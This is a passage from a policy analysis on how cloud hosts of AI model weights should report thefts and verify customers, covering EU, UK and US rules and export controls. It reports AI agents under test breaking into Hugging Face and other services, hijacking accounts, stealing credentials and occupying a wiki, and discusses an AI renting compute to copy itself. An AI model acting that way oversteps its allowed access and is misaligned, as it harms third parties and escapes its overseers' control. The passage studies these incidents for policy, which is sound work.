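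The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand corrective measures, ask a developer to withdraw a model in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will not apply until December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

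The Commission began by sending questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies, Borak (2026) reported on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*, the Commission wanted evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing models. A developer that runs its models on rented machines can't fully answer that request without describing its hosts, so it has a reason to seek contracts that let it inspect them.

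### Britain

Under British regulations from 2018, a cloud provider must report an incident within 72 hours if it has a substantial impact on the provision of the service. The host in the example would not have to report anything under this rule, which fits the criticism that cybersecurity law is mainly about disruption.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this by extending the rules to data centres, to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and to suppliers that the authorities designate as critical. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) describes it as the most significant reform of British cybersecurity law in nearly a decade.

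The UK government's proposed reporting duty for data centres includes incidents that "could have had" a significant impact on the operation or security of the systems behind the service. Covering security matters because a quiet theft would not disrupt operations, and "could have had" extends the duty to near misses. An operator that found an intruder beside a developer's servers might have to report it even if the intruder had copied nothing.

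A data centre with a significant incident would also have to alert customers who may be affected, according to Mondaq's *UK to Update Cyber Security Regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. This comes much closer than NIS2 to requiring hosts to tell the developer, because the duty depends on the effect on the customer rather than on whether the service keeps running.

Compliance Hub, which tracks such laws, recorded that the bill reached its committee stage in the House of Lords on September 1, 2026. It expected the bill to become law late that year but to have substantive effect only around 2028, after further regulations. On October 19, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

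### The United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, would create the broadest American reporting duty. It requires companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, to report serious incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA, but they need not comply until CISA issues a final rule. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) said in September that the rule could appear that month and could materially change who must report and what they must report.

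CISA's April 2024 draft rule counted a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems as a reportable incident, and it included break-ins that came through a cloud provider. If the final rule keeps both provisions, the host in the example would have to report to CISA, and so might the developer. CIRCIA alone would not require the host to tell its customer.

Until then, few federal reporting duties would apply to the theft. State breach-notification laws generally protect personal information such as Social Security numbers. A host listed in the United States must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to them. Losing a major customer's weights might well be material for CoreWeave, which depends on a few customers, but less clearly so for Amazon. This duty depends on how the theft might affect the share price, regardless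 of how dangerous the stolen model is.

California's SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, meaning models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. A framework could describe the developer's hosting arrangements, but the law places no duties on the host.

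SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer in the example therefore doesn't have to report anything to California, although a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act came closer to a useful rule in its original form. The version legislators passed in June 2025 treated theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act binds developers, as SB 53 does, and largely follows California's definitions, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

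The most prominent federal AI proposals also concentrate on developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, lawmakers proposed requiring developers to build a "kill switch" that could suspend or shut down a model facing severe risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. When the host runs the model, as in a managed model service, the developer would need the host's cooperation to use the switch. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would put developers' most advanced systems through a federal testing programme. Neither proposal sets rules for how hosts look after weights, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

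The suspected gap therefore exists in the United States, where a host could have a frontier model stolen and not have to report it to any government agency under the laws discussed here. In the EU, a cloud provider would probably have to report a malicious theft, as would a developer that had signed the code. The host would report to a national cybersecurity authority and the developer to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so officials might have to match up two accounts of the same theft. The developer might still depend on its contract for a warning from the host.

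### The security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) was the closest the United States came to directly regulating how hosts protect weights. The department issued this export regulation in January 2025 and abandoned it that May. A company that wanted standing approval to receive advanced chips for data centres abroad had to accept security conditions, several of which applied specifically to the unpublished weights of advanced models.

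The company had to classify such weights at the highest level for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, along with several extra controls. An independent assessor had to certify this every year. The server areas could not have windows, and the building needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

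Weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The company had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, work out how fast each one legitimately needed to send data, and cap it at that rate. If the weights could leak through an interface within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined program interface, such as one for querying the model.

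Sending out a one-terabyte model over six months takes about 63 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot sends far more text than that across all its users, so the restriction would have applied to almost any large commercial service. Such a service could still have operated, because answering questions was a permitted use, but the restriction would have ruled out giving an engineer or a customer a fast, general-purpose connection to the machine that held the weights.

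The rule also required the company to vet anyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for the governments, militaries or intelligence services of China and certain other countries, and run a programme to detect insider threats. These requirements would have applied to the hosts' technicians whom Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about.

Reporting was the weakest part. The company had to tell the Commerce Department if it failed to meet a requirement, and to keep records for five years. It had to report within 30 days any chips that went missing in transit. The conditions set no such deadline for missing weights and did not require the company to tell the developer.

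The duty also did not apply to hosts that operated only in the United States, because they did not need the export approval that carried the conditions. A company that broke the conditions risked losing its approval and its access to chips, along with other penalties under export law, but had no obligation to compensate the developer. The conditions were due to apply to approved companies by January 15, 2026, but the government dropped the rule before then.

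### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and store AI models and datasets, and it rents out computing power. Most of the models are public, so anyone may copy them, but customers also keep private ones there. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. In its first notice, the company reported access to internal datasets and credentials but not theft of a frontier model, so the incident is a better test of how companies share information than of how they protect weights.

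*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, says the agents had been probing the site and hijacking users' accounts since May. Fortune (2026) dates the main attack to July 9–13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, reported it to law enforcement, and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company was still checking whether it had lost customers' data, and did not know who was responsible or which model the attacker had used.

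According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16, unaware that its own agents were to blame. OpenAI's report gives the date as July 17. On July 19 OpenAI found that the agents had attacked one of its internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

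The table applies the laws to these dates. It assumes that Hugging Face became reasonably certain of the break-in on July 13 and that OpenAI learned of its role on July 20.

| Who had to tell whom | Law | Deadline | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face to a national authority in the EU | NIS2 | July 14 for a warning, July 16 for a fuller notification | Probably |
| Hugging Face to its customers | NIS2 | Without undue delay | Only if the incident threatened the service or put customers at risk |
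| Hugging Face to data-protection authorities | EU data-protection law | July 16 | Only if personal data leaked |
| Hugging Face to CISA | CIRCIA | July 16 | No, because the rule was not in effect |
| OpenAI to the EU's AI Office | AI Act and its code | July 25 under the code | Probably |
| OpenAI to California | SB 53 | August 4 | Doubtful |
| OpenAI to Hugging Face | None | None | No |

NIS2 probably applied to Hugging Face because it rents storage and computing on demand and has customers in Europe. Which regulator it would have to notify depended on where its main European establishment was, most likely Paris. Hugging Face's notice mentions law enforcement but no cybersecurity regulator, so it does not show whether the company made a NIS2 report. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His later view would not have removed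 the duty, because the test is whether the host suspected malice, and Hugging Face had strong reason to suspect it on July 13.

OpenAI appears to have easily met its deadline under the code. Foo (2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, had both told the Commission before the incidents became public. That puts OpenAI's message on or before July 21, when the Commission could not yet fine it for staying silent. Stegmüller reported in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office later asked both companies for more detail.

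Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. California law was less likely to require a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the most relevant clause covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. That clause excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion might not have applied, but California would also have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

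As the last entry in the table shows, no incident-reporting law required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about the harm it had caused the company, although OpenAI had the best evidence of what had happened. On July 27, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hugging Face wanted the full activity records of OpenAI's agents and that OpenAI had not agreed to provide them. OpenAI did contribute to the 23-page report that Hugging Face published soon afterwards. It also disclosed that its agents had breached several other public services, as *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) noted.

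If the agents had copied a customer's private model, that customer would have been in an equally weak position. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly "as required", but the law did not clearly require it to tell a developer that its weights had been stolen.

### What a notice duty for weights would have to specify

The trigger for notice should be unauthorised access to the weights, to the keys that decrypt them, or to a host system from which someone could reach either. California's test of death or injury comes far too late. The trigger should also include accidental exposure, because a stranger who downloads exposed weights has the same model as someone who steals them. NIS2 often leaves such exposure out.

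The host would also need to know which customers the duty covers. CoreWeave may not inspect OpenAI's files, and a landlord has no way to, so the developer would have to identify the accounts, servers or rooms that hold covered weights, based on a threshold such as the computing power used in training. That list would be valuable to a thief, so the rule would have to limit who could see it.

When several companies share a site, as in Lambda's Texas deal, a reporting duty that applied only to the company under contract with the developer would not cover a landlord whose guard found a door forced open. Each company in the chain should have to warn the developer directly, or at least warn the next company within a few hours.

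Hosts should notify the developer first, while it can still protect the weights. Copying a terabyte at ten megabytes a second takes about 28 hours, so a warning within 24 hours of the first alarm could arrive before the thief had finished. If the host waited until it was reasonably certain of an incident, as NIS2 allows, the warning might come too late. The deadline for notifying the developer should therefore run from reasonable suspicion, even though some warnings will turn out to be wrong.

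AI agents have made short reporting deadlines easier to meet. Hugging Face used them to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it said would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack data, so it used an open model on its own machines. To work this quickly, a host would need to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

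The report to the government needs a fixed deadline too. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months. It filed a report with the EU, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since the Act's only deadline is "without undue delay", outsiders could not tell whether the report was late. A deadline in hours, with a public record of whether the company met it, would avoid that problem without revealing anything about a theft. Both the host and the developer should report to one agency whose staff can judge what the stolen model could do.

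A reporting deadline doesn't help if the host isn't looking for incidents. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the earliest of the company's test incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. If the deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, a company with poor monitoring will miss it less often than one with good monitoring. A notice duty would therefore have to come with a duty to record access and outgoing traffic, and to keep those records long enough to investigate a theft discovered a year later.

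The first notice should state which version of the model was exposed, whether the files were encrypted, whether the keys were safe, how much data was taken and whether the intruder still had access. Later updates can cover the cause. The rule should also require the host and the developer to give each other their logs relevant to the theft, because each may hold information the other needs. Hugging Face's dispute with OpenAI over the agents' records shows why this sharing can't be voluntary.

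The rule would have to override contract terms that stop a host from talking to the authorities, such as those in Meta's agreement with CoreWeave, and protect the host from lawsuits over honest reports. Reporting should not count as an admission of fault, as the AI Act already provides. Otherwise the host's lawyers would have good reason to delay the notice until they knew who was to blame.

A fixed deadline is harder to set for public notice, because the developer, the public and the state may each want different timing. NIS2 already lets national authorities inform the public about an incident, or order the company to do so, when this is in the public interest. A rule for model weights could give the same power to the agency that receives the reports, and require thefts to be made public by a set deadline unless the agency gives written reasons for further delay.

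## Must a host know its customers?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules make a business verify who its customers are, and who owns them, before it deals with them, whereas duties to report a theft apply only after an attack on the host. Banks have worked under KYC rules for decades, mainly to hinder money laundering. American cloud providers have no general duty of this kind, but they must avoid dealing with people and companies on the government's sanctions lists. Since November 19, 2026, US export rules have also required ownership checks at data centres abroad that use advanced American chips.

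### Three reasons to check a customer

One reason for a host to check its customers' identities is to keep hostile ones away from the models it stores. A customer might attack the weights by sharing a machine with the developer, or by tampering with a rented server that the developer will use next, a risk Eclypsium demonstrated with an altered IBM server. The attacker would need only one small account. Identity checks are a weak defence because a spy can work through an honest company's account. Giving the developer its own machines and checking the firmware between customers removes most of the danger, whoever the other customers are.

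Another reason for a host to check its customers is to deny a thief the machines to run a stolen model. A thief who has the weights but no suitable chips would probably have to rent some. A host that checked its customers might refuse, or would at least have a record for investigators. The company the thief tries to rent from is usually not the one that lost the weights, so this duty cannot come from custody. It would have to apply to every company that rents out suitable chips, including those that have never stored a frontier model.

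Governments have pursued KYC mostly to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country. A government that wants to limit such rentals needs hosts to know which customers have Chinese owners.

| Purpose | Who benefits most | Smallest customer that matters | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
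| Keep hostile customers away from hosted weights | Developer | One account on a shared machine | None; left to contracts |
| Deny a thief the machines to run stolen weights | Public | One or two servers of AI chips | None beyond sanctions lists |
| Enforce export controls | State | About 95 servers of AI chips | Licences and ownership checks for data centres abroad |

### Egan and Heim's proposal

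In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out how know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI, which Microsoft had already suggested, might operate. They proposed that the US government require hosts to verify any customer whose computing use passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers that matched the government's high-risk profiles. The government could then tell hosts to refuse particular customers.

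The proposed threshold is a total number of computing operations. Hosts already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at what the customer is running. The government would revise the figure regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to American clouds. A host can cut off access to a rented chip at any time and knows how much computing each customer uses, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip after exporting it. They also expected a ban to make American companies lose business and push China towards its own suppliers.

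The scheme was meant to find people training frontier models. A footnote excluded the computing used to run finished models, so a thief with stolen weights would probably have fallen below the threshold. Another footnote raised the possibility of an AI system trying to rent computing for itself, for instance to make copies of itself. The scheme called for hosts to confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity. That would stop a system from opening an account in an invented name, but not from taking over an existing customer's account, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

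### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service to check their customers' identities, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers' training of powerful models. According to Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024), the department combined the two orders in one proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, published it as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

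The proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required each provider to run a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. If they all were US persons, the provider would have had nothing more to do.

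For a foreign customer or owner, the provider would collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which people used or managed the account. It would check these details against documents or other evidence. Its programme would have to specify when to refuse, restrict or close an account if the provider could not form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or anyone last used it.

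The proposal covered free trials and bare-metal servers as well as ordinary cloud accounts, and set no minimum size for identity checks. It also let the department order special measures against particular foreign countries or people.

The duty to report training was narrower. It concerned models with capabilities that could help in hacking and similar attacks, under technical conditions the department would set separately. A provider's duties would depend partly on its "knowledge", a term borrowed from export law. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out.

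The department has not turned the proposal into a binding rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the department could still finalise the identity-check requirements, but hosts need not follow the proposal in the meantime.

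### California's computing clusters

California came close to creating its own duty. SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

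The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Whenever a customer used enough of a cluster to train such a model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train one. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

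Unlike the Commerce Department's proposal, SB 1047 treated foreign and American customers the same. That suited a law about public safety, since an American company can also train a dangerous model. But very few companies have ever used 50,000 H100s at once, and a host that rents out that much equipment already knows the customer well, so it would have learned little from the identity check. The power to shut machines down mattered more, particularly if a thief or a malfunctioning model controlled them.

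Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. His criticism also applies to the cluster duties, which would have missed nearly every thief. California did not revive those duties in SB 53 the following year.

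### Export controls before November 2026

For most of the cloud industry's history, renting out a computer did not count as exporting it. BIS took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips over the internet that it was barred from buying.

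The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many chips each country could receive. Close allies had almost unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia had none, and dozens of countries in between faced national caps. Data-centre operators in the capped countries could avoid the caps by obtaining the standing approval that carried conditions on securing weights.

Each buyer could buy up to 26,900,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) in chips per year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. TPP is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power, and the limit is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

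The Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also restricted the unpublished weights of some advanced models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company sending such weights to a data centre abroad would generally have needed a licence, unless an exception for allies applied. This would have given hosts a direct reason to ask what their customers were storing.

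BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025 and then drafted a replacement that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. The government withdrew that draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, moved licence applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that the Chinese buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

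The exporter must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. For a Chinese cloud company, that could be most of its customers. The application must describe the buyer's customer checks and commit the facility to limiting what it rents out for both training and running models.

A Chinese data centre that buys H200s on these terms therefore has a clearer duty to know its customers than one in Virginia. BIS has said that it will routinely confirm the exporter's certifications, but it has limited means of inspecting a Chinese company's customer records, so it may not be able to tell how far the buyer complies.

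### The rule of November 19, 2026

The gap for rented chips outside China remained until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, as BIS acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can still comment until January 19, 2027.

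The rule regulates cloud services indirectly, through licences for advanced chips. A company needs a licence to export these chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give a covered customer a "significant volume" of computing power. A covered customer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China and Hong Kong. BIS decides applications case by case.

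Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule's preamble sometimes describes the customer as an entity and sometimes as companies. The difference would matter a great deal to a host with ten small Chinese customers, which might have to count them together toward that total. A cautious host would do so until BIS gave a clear answer.

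A host cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips across linked sites. The law firm explains that data centres are linked if their owner has networked them to work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Suppose a host gives a Chinese developer 300 H100s at each of three sites in different countries. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and a licence is necessary.

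The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre begins to serve covered customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original export. A host may therefore need a US licence to take on a large new customer, even if it has bought no new chips.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". For a host, losing access to the next generation of American chips could be worse than a fine. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments of this kind were legal. Hosts that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have some reason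 to object to those assertions.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see on shopping and social media sites, are exempt. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting large amounts of computing power for that purpose. But the exemption depends on what the customer runs, so a host relying on it needs to know more than the customer's name.

BIS also requires exporters and data centres to check their customers for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This is the closest current US law comes to a KYC duty. It goes beyond the 25% test in the 2024 proposal, although the licence requirement itself depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

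Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as monthly. An American cloud company could ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without that licence, but it would need a licence if it intended to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP there to a Chinese customer.

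The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the national caps and the control on weights. BIS kept its authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, wherever a company ships them. As a result, US export rules now limit how much computing a Chinese company can rent abroad but have no general category for the weights of a frontier model.

The new control also seems not to cover chips inside the United States. It refers to data centres "wherever located", but it regulates exports and transfers abroad, and a chip that stays in Virginia is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by a wide margin in January 2026, would address this by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the November rule, and it too will lapse if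 this Congress does not enact it.

### Two servers or ninety-five

The November threshold is easier to judge when converted into chips. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824.

A covered customer crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 with its 759th H100, since each H100 counts for 15,824. That many H100s fill about 95 servers of eight chips each. A little over 300 of Nvidia's later B200 chips would also cross the threshold.

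The threshold works well against anyone training a model at today's frontier from scratch. Even at their full theoretical 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold is less effective against a developer that can train efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. A customer with 758 of them could supply those hours in about five months without crossing the threshold. A limit on total operations, as Egan and Heim proposed, would cover a small customer that trains for a long time, but an exporter could not apply it when shipping the chips.

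Running a stolen model takes far less computing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold one terabyte of weights, and a thief would want some spare memory for the calculations. Two ordinary servers, with 16 chips in total, would be enough. Their combined TPP is 253,184, about 2% of the November threshold. A thief who compressed the weights to half that size, with some loss of quality, could run the model on one server.

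At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the two servers would cost $1,152 a day, which a criminal syndicate could easily afford. A customer just below the November threshold could run 47 copies of the stolen model at once, and each copy could serve many users.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's cluster definition (vetoed) | 10^20 operations a second | About 50,000 |
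| Diffusion Rule's small-purchase exemption (repealed) | 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| November 2026 rule (in force) | More than 12,000,000 TPP | 759 |
| Commerce Department's 2024 identity checks (never finalised) | Any account with a foreign customer or owner | One or fewer |
| What a thief needs to run a one-terabyte model | 253,184 TPP | 16 |

Only the 2024 identity checks would have applied to the thief in this example, and only if the thief was foreign or had a foreign partner with a large enough stake. The November rule also does not cover a syndicate based in a country without an arms embargo, however many chips it rents. A Chinese customer could avoid the rule by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected hosts, none of which would know about the other rentals.

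These gaps matter if a government presents the November rule as protection against stolen weights, though they are not mistakes in an export control meant to slow Chinese AI development. To protect against stolen weights, a rule would have to cover customers of any nationality who rent even one full server of the most capable chips.

Such a rule would still not stop an intelligence agency with its own data centres, or a wealthy syndicate that could buy two servers second-hand. KYC would be most useful against terrorists and smaller criminal groups, which are less likely to own suitable hardware. These attackers also worried Karnofsky most when he defended Anthropic's security policy.

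### An order about users' nationality

In June 2026 the US government went further than asking who owned a customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the company received an export control directive on June 12. The directive told it to suspend all access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

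Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. It did not explain why it could not exclude only foreigners, but a company with hundreds of millions of users presumably does not know all their nationalities and could not learn them in an evening. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

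The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Hosts that offer managed model services would face the same question, since they, rather than the developer, hold the users' accounts. Ordinary know-your-customer checks would not be enough, because a host may know that a German company owns an account without knowing which employees use it or what their nationalities are.

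An order like this could also affect a host as custodian. If it covered everyone with access to the weights, the host would have to remove foreign technicians from the machines that store them, possibly within hours. A host that already limited access to those machines to a short list of named people could comply without closing a data centre.

The government can therefore still act against a particular model by sending a letter, even though the Diffusion Rule's control on weights was repealed. But a host cannot plan for a letter as it can for a published rule, and Anthropic complained that the process was neither transparent nor clear.

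### Objections to checking customers

The most practical objection concerns resellers, the many companies that buy computing in bulk from a large host and sell it in smaller pieces. The host sees one account where there may be hundreds of users. The internet infrastructure trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the Commerce Department's proposal ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information.

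To deal with this, the proposal would have required providers to ensure that their foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, and the November rule covers indirect as well as direct access. Making the large host responsible for its resellers is reasonable if it can inspect their records and cut them off. It works less well where the chips themselves change hands. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Checking a buyer's name and address would not reveal a plan to pass chips on.

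Shell companies are a similar problem. Five partners who each own 20% of a company fall below a 25% ownership threshold. The 2024 proposal would still have covered any partner with substantial control, but the host would have depended heavily on what the customer told it. A foreign intelligence agency could also buy a real business with years of tax returns.

That is a good reason not to rely on KYC against states, but it is a weaker objection when the thief is a small group in a hurry. Setting up a convincing company takes time and leaves payment records, addresses and names that investigators can follow later, even if the host approves the account. The delay may also let the developer warn hosts before the stolen model is running.

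Small hosts worry about the cost. i2Coalition argued that the proposal did not coherently define which services it covered and gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" programme had to contain. Someone renting a server for a personal website would have gone through much the same identity check as someone renting AI chips. The group wanted the industry to develop and test anti-abuse programmes before the department imposed any rule.

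This objection is much weaker if the duty covers only powerful AI chips. Renting the thief's 16 chips for a month would cost about $35,000 at the price assumed above, so even a check costing several hundred dollars would add little. The rule could exempt hobbyists and students who rent a single chip for an afternoon. A small host could also use a verification service or adopt its supplier's programme, as the 2024 proposal allowed resellers to do.

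Exempting hosts below a certain size, the usual concession to small companies, would defeat the purpose. If only hosts with tens of thousands of chips had to check their customers, thieves would go to smaller ones. Small hosts have as much reason as large ones to want a rule that covers every seller, because a host that checks its customers voluntarily may lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

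On privacy, Egan and Heim replied that hosts already know how much computing each customer uses, so a scheme based on usage would not require them to collect anything more sensitive. This is true of the threshold, but the identity check would require many hosts to start keeping a list of beneficial owners, payment details and internet addresses, which would be attractive to hackers. Some customers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as activists whose governments want to find them.

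The 2024 proposal would have limited who could see these records and required providers to protect them, for example with encryption. Restricting the duty to customers renting whole servers of advanced chips would protect most people even better, because activists rarely need such equipment. Checking a customer's identity is also far less intrusive than monitoring what the customer does after sign-up. It does not require the host to read the customer's data, so KYC would not conflict with the terms that stop CoreWeave from inspecting OpenAI's files.

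Hosts can also use KYC to exclude unpopular customers. A host that can refuse anyone it does not fully trust might refuse a rival or a company the government dislikes. A law that gave hosts a duty to serve would have to list failed verification as a ground for refusal and give customers a way to correct mistakes. The 2024 proposal required providers to plan for redress when they could not verify a customer, but left the details to each provider.

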